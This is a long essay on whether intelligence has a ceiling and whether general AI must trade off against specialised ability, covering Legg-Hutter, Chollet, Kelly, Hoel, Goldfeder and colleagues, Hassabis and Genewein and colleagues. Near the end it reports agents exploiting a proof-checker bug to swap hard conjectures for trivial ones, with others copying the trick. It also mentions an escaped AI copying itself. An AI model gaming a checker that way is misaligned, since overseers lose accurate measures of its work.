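# Limits to intelligence, and the trade-off between specialised and general ability in artificial systems

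## What intelligence, generality and limits mean here

For most of its history, artificial intelligence produced machines that beat people at one thing and failed at everything else. A chess program could not translate a sentence. Newer systems write, translate, program and solve mathematics problems within a single model, and several companies now hope to build a machine that outperforms people at practically every mental task. Some researchers think that this goal rests on a mistake. Their case usually runs together three claims:

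- Intelligence has a ceiling, a level of ability that no system can pass.
- Ability in one domain costs ability in another, so a system that keeps getting better at chess must at some point get worse at something else.
- A machine superhuman at everything is therefore a bad target, either because the description makes no sense or because building the thing would be unwise.

Many arguments about AI catastrophe concern a system that outperforms humanity at science, strategy, persuasion and hacking all at once, and so escapes human correction. Such a system would be less likely if intelligence had a limit close to human ability, or if being general made a system much worse at each task. Neither would remove the danger from a narrow system that was superhuman only at hacking.

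Whether the "therefore" in the last claim holds depends on what one means by "intelligence", "general" and "limit".

### Intelligence as performance

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses dozens of expert definitions into one sentence, which it then turns into a formula: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

An agent is anything that acts, such as a program, a dog or a person. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody tosses two coins repeatedly, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after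 a while and changes its guess. They think almost any game, problem or test can be described as an agent interacting with an environment.

The score of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its universal intelligence;
- E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those whose behaviour, chance included, a computer program can describe;
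- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in the environment μ, with the rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1;
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that μ carries in the sum, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

Some such weighting is unavoidable, because the sum covers infinitely many environments and would not be finite if they all counted equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

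The weighting can give very low scores to specialists, systems built for one narrow family of tasks. One example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, then takes the action with the highest recorded reward nine times in ten and a random one otherwise. To see why, suppose that only two environments existed, a simple one with K = 3 and a complex one with K = 10, giving weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that is perfect in the complex environment and useless in the simple one scores about 0.001, while an agent that collects half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores about 0.06, some sixty times as much.

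Legg and Hutter reached their ranking by argument because no computer can calculate K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the score as computable only asymptotically, meaning that a calculation can get closer to it but never finish. This makes a practical test hard to build.

The weights are also the part of the definition most open to criticism. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A more technical worry is that the value of K depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, but Legg and Hutter concede that this can be enough to reverse the order of two agents. They expected the effect to be minor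 for very capable machines. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, allows that it may be more than a theoretical nuisance.

The formula bears directly on the first of the three claims because it defines intelligence in a way that gives it a ceiling. The weights add up to at most 1, and so does the reward in each environment, so no agent can score above 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that no computer could run. The ceiling tells us very little, because humans might score 0.9 or 0.0001. Legg and Hutter did not know which, but they suspected that people might not score especially well, since much of the brain serves the particular senses people have.

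### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, objects to measuring skill at tasks the developers know in advance. They can give a system the skill by writing in the knowledge by hand, as the makers of a chess program do, or by adding more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a vast number of game situations, each with the right move, and handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, the program could master any video game, but what it stored for one game would not help it play a different one.

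His real-life example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. It beat top human players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

So Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Four things enter into the measurement:

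- the scope, which is the set of tasks on which one compares systems;
- the priors, or what the system knows before it starts;
- the experience, or how much practice it gets;
- the generalisation difficulty, roughly how far the test situations depart from anything in the practice.

If two systems have the same priors and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. In the formal version, Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. For example, a training procedure for neural networks is a system, and the finished network that plays one game is a skill program. Intelligence is a property of the system, even though the skill program achieves the high score.

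The two definitions disagree most clearly about a machine that consists only of an impossibly large table of ready-made answers. Legg and Hutter accept that this machine is intelligent if the table works across a huge range of environments, however absurd its insides. For Chollet, it has skill without intelligence, because it relies entirely on priors and learns nothing. The gap is narrower in less exotic cases, because the Legg-Hutter score counts reward from the first step onwards, so an agent that learns quickly collects more of it. However, the score does not subtract the advantage an agent gets from built-in knowledge.

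They also imply different ceilings. The ceiling on performance is the best result anyone could achieve on a task, and the ceiling on efficiency is the smallest amount of experience from which any learner could reach that result. A program that has played noughts and crosses a million times may never make a mistake, which puts it at the performance ceiling, but it is far from the efficiency ceiling because the game can be learned from far fewer games.

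Chollet does not claim that his is the only true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical objection, which concerns Chollet's own test, the ARC series of abstract puzzles. He designed the puzzles to be easy for people and hard to pass by memorising, but a system's score may reflect skill at that kind of puzzle more than general intelligence.

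### General and universal

In a public dispute over the word "general" in 2025, Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, dismissed the idea of general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*.

Universal intelligence, as measured by the Legg-Hutter score, is average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks given more weight. General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, a wide range of tasks, and people disagree about how wide. Hassabis uses an unusual standard, calling human brains general because they could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds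 of problem it learns from.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that humans are neither universal nor general. They say that even if a brain could compute anything in principle, a real one has limited memory, time and attention, and copes with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Both sides may be right, since Hassabis is talking about what a brain could do with unlimited resources and his critics about what it does with the resources it has. Chollet avoids this disagreement by treating generality as a matter of degree, always relative to some scope of tasks. He considers human thought highly specialised relative to all conceivable tasks, and he rejects universal intelligence as a goal for the field. He still sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is the maximum, and he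 expects that people may build systems with a broader scope than their own.

Two further terms are defined relative to human ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Writers also use the term in many other ways, and Goldfeder and colleagues list seven definitions and criticise them all. A superintelligence is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. As an illustration, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. No matter how far AlphaFold surpasses people at predicting the shapes of proteins, it is not a superintelligence, because it does only that one task.

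The definition of superintelligence covers only tasks "of human interest", so a superintelligence does not have to be universal. It could fail at infinitely many computable tasks that nobody will ever care about and still meet the definition. An argument against universal intelligence is therefore not automatically an argument against superintelligence.

### Ceilings and trade-offs

Suppose that a laboratory has a fixed budget of computing power, data and known methods, and that it marks its systems out of 100 at translation and at chess. Suppose further that the budget allows any pair of marks that add up to 150 or less. With invented figures, three systems and a capable human might look like this:

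| | Translation | Chess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95 | 55 | 150 |
| System B | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| System C | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Capable human | 50 | 40 | 90 |

Systems A and B lie on the trade-off frontier, the set of designs that cannot improve on one task without getting worse on another. To gain five marks at chess, the makers of A would have to give up five at translation. System C lies below the frontier. With the same budget, its makers could raise its scores to 80 and 70, a gain of 20 marks on each task.

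This makes the evidence hard to interpret. A new system can beat its predecessor at everything even if a frontier exists, because the predecessor may have been like C. A system can also lose one skill while gaining another without having reached the frontier, because its makers may have trained it badly.

The frontier also moves as the budget grows. If the marks can add up to 180, A can keep its 95 at translation and reach 85 at chess. At 200, a system can get the maximum score of 100 on both, so the trade-off between these two tasks disappears. A real frontier would hardly be a straight line, but it would move in the same way.

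The three claims are separate. A ceiling does not imply a trade-off. Noughts and crosses and Connect Four both have perfect strategies, and a computer with room for both programs can play both games perfectly. Nor does a trade-off imply that a machine superhuman at everything is a bad target. In the table, all three systems beat the human at both tasks, even though two of them face a strict trade-off, where doing better at one task means doing worse at the other. Whether this is possible in reality depends on where the frontier lies, which can't be inferred from the fact that one exists. The third claim can also hold without the other two, since a person might think such a machine is possible but oppose it as too dangerous.

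Researchers hold these claims in different combinations. Goldfeder and colleagues believe that finite resources force specialisation and that AGI is a flawed goal, but they want machines that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Genewein and colleagues accept that any intelligence faces limits, such as the speed of light and problems that no computer can solve, but they think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability.

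Most of the disagreement involves three broad views. One is that every mind, including the human mind, is specialised, and "general intelligence" describes nothing real. Another is that general ability can rise far above the human level. The third is that the world limits what intelligence can achieve. Past some point, better thinking achieves little because experiments take time, moving materials takes energy, and some events can't be predicted. A person could combine this third view with either of the other two.

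## The view that every mind is specialised

On this view, the human mind is one specialised mind among many possible ones. People are good at the things that kept their ancestors alive, just as squirrels are good at remembering where they left their acorns. Machines will add new kinds of mind, some of them very powerful, but none will be good at everything.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, and Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, each published a version of this view in 2017. Goldfeder and colleagues published theirs in February 2026. All of them believe that abilities trade off against one another, but they disagree about how far machines can surpass people.

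### Kelly's many dimensions

Kelly wrote *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) against the prediction that AI will soon outgrow humanity and take over. He thinks that this prediction rests on five assumptions for which nobody has evidence, and he answers them with five claims of his own:

- Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.
- Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either.
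- Cost will restrict attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
- No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
- Intelligence is only one of the things that progress requires.

The last claim is about how the world slows progress, and it could be true even if minds were perfectly general. The other claims all relate to specialisation.

Kelly first argues against the idea that intelligence is a ladder, with small animals on the low rungs, geniuses higher up and AI above them. If it were, one could rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence, and he says that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Machines are already uneven in the same way, since a calculator is better than any person at arithmetic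 but can do nothing else.

Even if intelligence has many dimensions, a machine might still beat people on all of them. To rule that out, Kelly needs another premise: "You cannot optimize every dimension." He considers this an engineering rule for everything made or born. A mind could do many things passably, like a Swiss army knife, but specialists would do each of them better. He compares this with physical machines, which after 200 years of industry can as a class outrun, outlift and outcut any person, although no single machine beats an average human at everything physical.

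The rule implies that specialists will beat a do-everything mind, but such a mind could still beat humans, like the systems in the translation and chess example. The comparison with physical machines comes closer to supporting Kelly's view because it concerns humans directly. But it might only show that factories had little use for a machine that runs, lifts and cuts.

His argument about limits has a similar gap. Kelly points out that temperature, speed, space and time are all finite as far as scientists know, and infers that reason is finite too. He then asks what evidence there is that "the limit is not us", or only a short distance above us. But we can't infer where a quantity's limit lies from the fact that it is finite. A reader's comment beneath Hoel's essay gives the example of speed. Nothing can go faster than light, yet machines can be enormously fast by human standards. Kelly's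 own examples also count against a limit at the human level, at least in arithmetic and memory. People could still be at the maximum in some other dimension, but one would have to show this for each dimension separately.

Kelly makes the claim about cost in response to the idea that any computer can carry out any computation, so silicon should be able to run a human mind. He argues that this holds only with unlimited memory and time. Real machines have to answer in time to be useful, and what a machine is made of affects which kinds of thinking it can do quickly. He concludes that silicon minds will be unlike ours, which he regards as their main advantage. Some hard problems may require people to invent a new kind of thinking and combine it with their own.

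Kelly therefore expects hundreds of new "extra-human" kinds of mind, many of which will exceed people in some dimensions. He admits he could be wrong, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI above zero. He compares this risk to that of an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but should not determine policy on everything else.

### Hoel's no free lunch principle

Three months after Kelly, Hoel argued that most of the five claims come from one disagreement about what intelligence is. His essay, now in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, contrasts two views of intelligence.

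In the "deistic" picture, intelligence is a single quantity, with rocks at the bottom of the scale and a practically all-knowing AI at the top. Hoel does not think the label alone refutes anyone. He finds the picture in a diagram by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that runs from mice through Einstein to an AI that has repeatedly improved itself, and he thinks the Legg-Hutter score fits the picture perfectly. He expects even Einstein would do badly on that score, because people are hopeless at most possible problems, such as finding the two pixels of the same colour on a television screen.

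In the evolutionary view, being intelligent means being adapted to a small region of the space of all problems. Different intelligences, such as an AI that flies planes and another that filters spam, coexist like the plants, birds and insects on the "tangled bank" at the end of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

Hoel supports the evolutionary picture with what he calls the no free lunch principle, which is that adapting something to one purpose handicaps it for others, in evolution, learning and engineering alike. He takes the name from the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which all learning or search methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible problem. His principle is broader and less exact than the theorems, which he does not want to rely on because they give no extra weight to the problems that are likely to occur.

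Hoel's main argument for the principle is an analogy. Imagine an organism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade (a hardy microscopic animal), multiply faster than any bacterium and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Nobody could build this organism, even though it can be defined, and Hoel thinks the same is true of superintelligence. He thinks no single brain or network could play perfect Go, spot the matching pixels instantly, move with agility, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor huge numbers and plan world domination.

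In the analogy, the organism has to beat every specialist at its own specialty, whereas a superintelligence only has to beat human experts. It could lose to dedicated Go and factoring programs and still qualify. Hoel would need to show that a mind can't beat humans in every field. The orcas and bacteria don't show that, because they are specialists rather than mediocre all-rounders.

The reader who made the comparison with the speed of light raised a related objection, that the theorems do not prevent humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader also argued that evolution shaped the trade-offs in the human mind for an environment that has mostly disappeared, so an AI could give up the ability to throw stones accurately at mammoths and get better at predicting the stock market.

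*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a direct reply to Kelly and Hoel, argues that when they generalise from biology to all intelligence, they partly confuse the constraints on evolved minds with constraints on any mind, though it also expresses uncertainty about the most pessimistic forecasts of AI catastrophe.

Hoel also gave evidence from the AI of the time. Networks trained on one task were notoriously bad at others, which he called implicit proof of the principle. He also pointed to results from Julian Togelius, a researcher who builds programs that play computer games, in which no program did well across a set of fairly similar games. And he argued that even a decent generalist would lose to specialists that sacrifice some abilities to maximise others. He thought this was already happening to people as narrow networks took over their work.

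Newer systems have weakened this evidence, as Hoel partly acknowledges. In a note added to the essay, he concedes that individual agents can now do very well at multiple tasks without switching between separate modules as he had described. He now expects to see "human-equivalent" general AI in his lifetime, but he stands by the principle and still thinks that true superintelligence is impossible. The essay gives no reason why, once a single system can match people across the full range of tasks, the disadvantages of generality should become insurmountable just above that level.

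Hoel still considers AI dangerous. In *I am Bing, and I am evil* (2023), he puts it beside nuclear weapons and climate change as a threat to the whole species, whether or not a runaway superintelligence is possible. He thinks a small advantage may have been enough for *Homo sapiens* to eliminate the Neanderthals. In *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (September 2026), he wrote that he had got "several critically important things wrong about AI" and urged voters and politicians to take control of dangerous AI experiments away from the companies.

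### Blind spots, chess and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues also start from evolution, but they want to build machines that surpass people. Their argument has roughly four steps.

Goldfeder and colleagues begin by arguing that humans only seem general. People who call human intelligence general may mean that an educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving about, thinking abstractly and recognising objects. Or they may mean that a human can train for any given task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both ideas are circular, because they define generality by what humans can do and then use humans as the model of it. People rarely notice the tasks they are hopeless at, so they do not count them. Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. To Goldfeder and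 colleagues, this suggests that a task feels easy when human survival depended on it, however difficult it really is.

The paper uses chess to show how poorly adapted humans can be outside that range. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest player in history, so he represents the best that human learning has achieved at the game. Yet it is no longer very hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. The paper concludes that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

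Carlsen's losses to computers are strong evidence against Kelly's suggestion that humans might be at the maximum, since a lifetime of training left an exceptional person far below the limit of what is possible in chess. They are weaker evidence that humans are not general, because generality depends on how many things a mind can learn rather than how well it does any one of them. A mind could be mediocre at a million tasks, compared with the best possible machine, and still be a generalist.

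Goldfeder and colleagues argue from finite resources. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy equally among *n* tasks, each task gets 1/*n* of the total, which approaches zero as *n* grows. A system that devotes the same energy to a few tasks should do better at them. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from this, and from the no-free-lunch theorems, that a system able to do anything computable is not feasible.

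The arithmetic is right, but it only rules out doing equally well at infinitely many tasks. Even the Legg-Hutter score, which the paper rejects as infeasible on these grounds, does not require that. Its weights have a finite sum, so some finite list of environments carries 99% of the total weight, although the list might be impossibly long in practice. If the list includes only tasks that people care about, each task gets a share above zero, and a bigger energy budget increases that share. The argument also treats the tasks as having nothing in common. When two tasks share structure, energy spent on one partly counts towards the other, and the paper acknowledges that learning several such tasks together can help.

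One reason to specialise is negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another. This can happen when the network lacks the capacity for both tasks or when they require conflicting changes to its parameters. Another reason is that finding the best plan can take impossibly long in the worst case. An agent that handles only certain environments and goals can use their regularities to avoid such cases.

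In the last step of their argument, Goldfeder and colleagues think it highly unlikely that one AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would beat a specialist at either task. They cite AlphaFold as a successful specialist.

They allow one exception. The combined system might match the specialists if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending each request to a dedicated part of itself. Some large models already activate different parts of the network for different inputs, and they take this as an acknowledgement that sharing the whole network across tasks has limits. The exception weakens their case considerably, because a single machine that excels at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry is a generalist, however it is arranged inside.

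### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

The paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI, as a replacement for AGI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. It does not have to be good at all of these tasks at once.

Goldfeder and colleagues measure this ability by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They prefer this to a list of tests because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited. They admit that their definition is close to Chollet's, but unlike him, they refuse to call such an ability general and reject human intelligence as the benchmark for progress.

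Speed is hard to measure. Testers would still have to choose which tasks to time, and a system that is quick at those may be slow at others. A system could also be quick because its makers gave it more computers or most of the relevant knowledge beforehand. Unlike a bare measure of speed, Chollet's definition tries to correct for prior knowledge and practice.

The "bitter lesson" is AI researcher Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with him, but argue that this does not count against SAI, because knowing about a domain is different from concentrating on it. As computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein folder, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. Similarly, a program could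 learn chess entirely by playing against itself and still spend all its training on chess.

This makes the two ideas consistent. It does not show that concentrating on one subject continues to help, because a system trained on many subjects might learn something from the others that is useful for proteins.

### A generalist under another name?

The three versions seem to lead to quite different conclusions. Kelly thinks that the limits of intelligence may be close to our own level and that a superhuman AI is very unlikely. Hoel says in his essay that superintelligence is impossible. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that because the human mind is narrow, human performance is a poor guide to what machines can achieve, and they want machines that go well beyond it.

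Goldfeder and colleagues may even want a generalist. General intelligence includes the ability to learn many tasks, so a system that can learn to beat humans at anything humans do has it by definition. They anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about a word, and reply that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. They say that calling humans general has led people to set the needlessly narrow goal of imitating humans. This is a reason to stop using humans as the standard, but researchers could do that and keep the word "general".

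A more substantial difference is between having many skills and being able to acquire them. Chollet distinguishes the system that learns from the programs it produces. On that distinction, an SAI could be a general learner that produces specialised programs, such as one for proteins and another for laundry, neither of which could do the other's task. The paper's remarks on building systems from specialised modules fit this reading. The paper also casts doubt on whether any single system could adapt as humans do, and suggests that adaptation will need a variety of models.

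The difference matters less the faster the system learns. If retraining for a new task takes a year, a laboratory with an SAI has one specialist at a time and must choose the task carefully, but if it takes a minute, the laboratory can treat the SAI as though it already had every skill. The reader who replied to Hoel similarly suggested that software could temporarily reshape itself for each task. In his 2023 essay, Hoel also imagines an escaped AI copying itself about a million times. If an SAI did the same, each copy could learn a different trade, and the group might be superhuman at everything even though no single copy would be.

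By definition, an SAI has to be able to learn every task that humans can do, and any task outside the human range that has "utility". The requirement of utility excludes infinitely many pointless tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues leave the word undefined, mentioning economic value and social agreement as candidates, and say that their argument does not depend on the choice. If "utility" covers whatever else people would like done, an SAI can learn every task on which anyone would judge a superintelligence.

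## The view that general ability can far exceed the human level

People who expect general systems to far outperform humans can still accept that specialisation helps. They think the breadth of the human mind proves that broad ability is possible, and that its weaknesses leave machines a lot of room to surpass it. Hassabis has publicly defended the claim that the human mind is broad, and Genewein and colleagues, at his company, have argued in detail that machines could surpass it.

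### The exchange of December 2025

LeCun started the argument on a podcast, where he called general intelligence "complete BS". As The Decoder reported, he said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general. His main example was chess. A player chooses a good move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, and people play badly compared with machines because they do not have enough memory to explore many branches. In February 2026 he added route planning and solving equations as examples, according to the Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He said that human intelligence feels general because people can only imagine problems they are able to understand.

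Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general with universal intelligence. His theoretical reason for calling brains "extremely general" was that they, like large AI models, are approximate Turing machines. He also used the chess example to support his own view. Carlsen may not play perfectly, since he has a finite memory and limited time for each move, but Hassabis finds it incredible that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering can play so well. He added that such brains also invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

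The point about invention is a good reply to Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that humans adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Humans design airliners, so either that range is very wide or humans can also adapt outside it. But in either case we don't know how many tasks are beyond human ability, and LeCun argues that we would not notice them.

### Brains as Turing machines

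A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can run any program written on the tape. A person with unlimited time and paper could do the same by following the instructions by hand, and so could solve any problem that a computer can solve.

Computational universality implies little about what a finite mind can do. At one step per second, without sleep, a person would take almost 32 years to carry out a billion steps, which a laptop can do in about a second. A home computer from the 1980s would also be universal if someone attached unlimited memory to it, but nobody would call it generally intelligent.

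Hassabis's claim is about learning, which requires finding a program as well as running it. In principle, a universal machine can learn by trying every possible program until one fits the data. But each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, and there are about 10^30 programs 100 bits long. A useful learner has to find a good program quickly and from little data, and being universal does not guarantee either.

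In a paper with Goldfeder, LeCun doubts that brains are even approximately universal, but his main rejoinder is that a real brain can handle only a tiny fraction of problems. For example, a rule that sorts black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels into two groups has to give an answer for each of about 10^30 possible pictures. Almost all such rules have no pattern, so the only way to store one is as a list of about 10^30 answers, which no brain could hold.

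This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that real brains can learn anything computable. It does not show that humans are narrow compared with machines, because no existing computer could hold the list either. Also, no one would want to learn most of these rules.

LeCun and Hassabis agree that a lack of memory limits human chess players. LeCun blames it for people's poor chess, and Hassabis blames it, along with a lack of time, for Carlsen's imperfections. If these shortages are what hold people back, a machine with more memory and time should be able to do better.

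They differ more about how to build such a machine. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Hassabis wants AGI to have all human cognitive capabilities, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. In January 2026 he considered existing systems "nowhere near" this, partly because they could not learn continually or from a few examples. LeCun said that language models would never achieve this because they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. By May, Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

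### Six advantages of digital systems

Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum, measured in theory by the Legg-Hutter score, with AIXI at the top. The human level has no special status on this scale. They do not expect real machines to progress evenly along it, and they think the first AGI would already be superhuman at many tasks.

A continuous scale does not show that machines can pass the human level, so the argument depends on how computers differ from brains. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems:

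- They can take in and produce information very fast. A language model can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster on faster computers, or follow more lines of thought in parallel.
- They can have a far larger working memory, and can memorise large parts of the internet.
- They can move to a different computer, perhaps even while running.
- Their owners can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause or restore them at will.
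- They can share experience. What happens to one copy can help to train the others, and identical copies can directly pool the changes that learning makes to their networks.

All six grow with computing power. People also benefit from faster computers, but much less.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly gains from better chips (1.5 times), more investment (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times), which gives about 11, and round down. If this growth continued for ten years, which they do not claim it will, effective computing power would increase by a factor of ten billion. For each copy of an AI that can run today, ten billion could run then, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

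Even if individual AIs stopped improving at the level of a median human, developers could still run millions of them, each much faster than a person, and organise them into something like companies or research fields. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that such a collective would fall short of superintelligence. They call a plateau near human level unlikely, at least for collectives of AIs, but are less sure about single systems.

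I would expect the argument to work best for problems that divide into parts, or whose answers are easy to check.

A million mediocre mathematicians might never have an idea that one great mathematician would have. Genewein and colleagues leave open which kinds of task a group can do better than its members. A superintelligent collective might also consist of specialists, which would fit Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation, although today's groups of AIs often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising.

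Digital systems also have disadvantages. Analogue hardware, such as a brain, could in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has also argued that because people communicate slowly, they have to compress what they know into deep, abstract models of the world. A machine that exchanges information quickly, he argues, has less need of such models and may never learn to form them.

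### The bitter lesson

Extra computing power helps only if a system's methods can use it. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) used the history of four fields to argue for methods that can.

In chess, many researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Kasparov relied on deep search. Search succeeded in Go some 20 years later, in programs that also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by researchers. Human knowledge helped at first in each case, then held the field back as computing became cheaper. Sutton concludes that developers should build in only the ability to search and to learn, because both seem to keep improving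 indefinitely as computing power grows.

The history of chess and Go suggests that the human level is not a natural stopping point, since programs surpassed it once they stopped depending on human expertise. This history is weaker evidence about general ability, because Sutton's general methods mostly produced specialised programs. The program that beat Kasparov, for example, could not recognise speech.

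Genewein and colleagues add that brute-force search fails in practically every domain except toy problems, and they include chess among the failures. If a player has about 30 legal moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead means considering almost 600 trillion sequences. Looking one move further takes 30 times as much computing power. Strong chess programs search only a tiny part of these sequences, using estimates of which positions are promising.

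Such shortcuts rely on assumptions about the problem. If the assumptions rule out the best solution, the system cannot find it with any amount of computing power. A system can learn better assumptions from broad data, but Genewein and colleagues expect the returns to diminish eventually, and further progress to then require new ideas. They also say that letting today's models think for longer stops helping fairly soon. Sutton's lesson therefore does not imply that anyone with enough computers can build a superintelligence.

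### How far below the frontier are people?

A system must give up some of one ability to gain more of another only when it is at the frontier, the limit of what is achievable. A machine could therefore outperform people at every task, even if no mind can be the best at all of them, but only if people are far enough below the frontier that the machine's makers face.

Carlsen's losses to chess programs seem to show that human brains fall short of what is possible, but a program that only plays chess can't establish this. The human brain could be at a limit where it can't get better at chess without getting worse at other things, such as walking, talking and recognising faces. To prove otherwise, someone would have to build a system that used no more resources than a brain, matched people at all of these other things and played better chess.

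The argument is stronger if the machine can use more resources. In the earlier example, which used invented scores, the capable human scored 50 at translation and 40 at chess. Suppose that 90 is the highest total a brain can reach, given that it has to run on food and fit inside a skull. Any redesign that improved the human at one task would then make them worse at the other. System B, which has more resources, still scores 75 at both. So even if human brains were as well designed as their physical limits allow, a system running in a data centre could be far more capable.

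The main question is whether more resources improve ability at all kinds of tasks or only at tasks like chess. Genewein and colleagues point to scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how a model's performance improves with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. These formulas have often been accurate, though they have failed in some settings. They also typically predict average performance, which can rise while performance on some tasks stays flat or falls.

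### What would refute it

The clearest evidence against this view would be AI performance that levelled off near the human level on many different kinds of task, and stayed there even when developers added computing power and changed their methods. The tasks would have to allow scores above the human level, because otherwise the plateau could reflect the maximum score.

Language models might also plateau near the human level for lack of training data. They learn mostly from human writing, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, avoided this problem in chess and Go by generating its own games, but there the rules determined who won. Few subjects offer such reliable feedback, and models that train naively on their own output can get worse.

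Another possibility is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Today's models may be good at recombining concepts that people have already worked out, but unable to form new ones from raw data. They think a model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but no individual from that time could have done so either. Hassabis has suggested the fairer test of whether an AI could discover general relativity with the information Einstein had. If much larger models kept failing tests like this, that would be evidence of a ceiling on individual systems. A collective might still get past it, unless adding more copies also stopped helping.

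Trade-offs could refute the view more directly. Suppose developers built a system roughly as capable as a human at most tasks, then found that every further gain in one domain caused a loss in another. If larger budgets and better designs did not reduce the losses, the frontier would be close to the human level.

A defender of this view could explain away almost any single failure, because Genewein and colleagues suggest a possible way around each bottleneck they list. Apparent successes can also mislead. In one experiment they describe, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, although some agents protested and tried to alert the organisers. Anyone who looked only at the number of problems solved would have thought the agents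 were getting better at mathematics.

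## The view that the world limits what intelligence can do

A machine could think better than any person and still have to wait years to find out whether a cancer drug works. On this view, intelligence may keep growing, but each increase achieves less because data, experiments, materials and people become the limits on progress.

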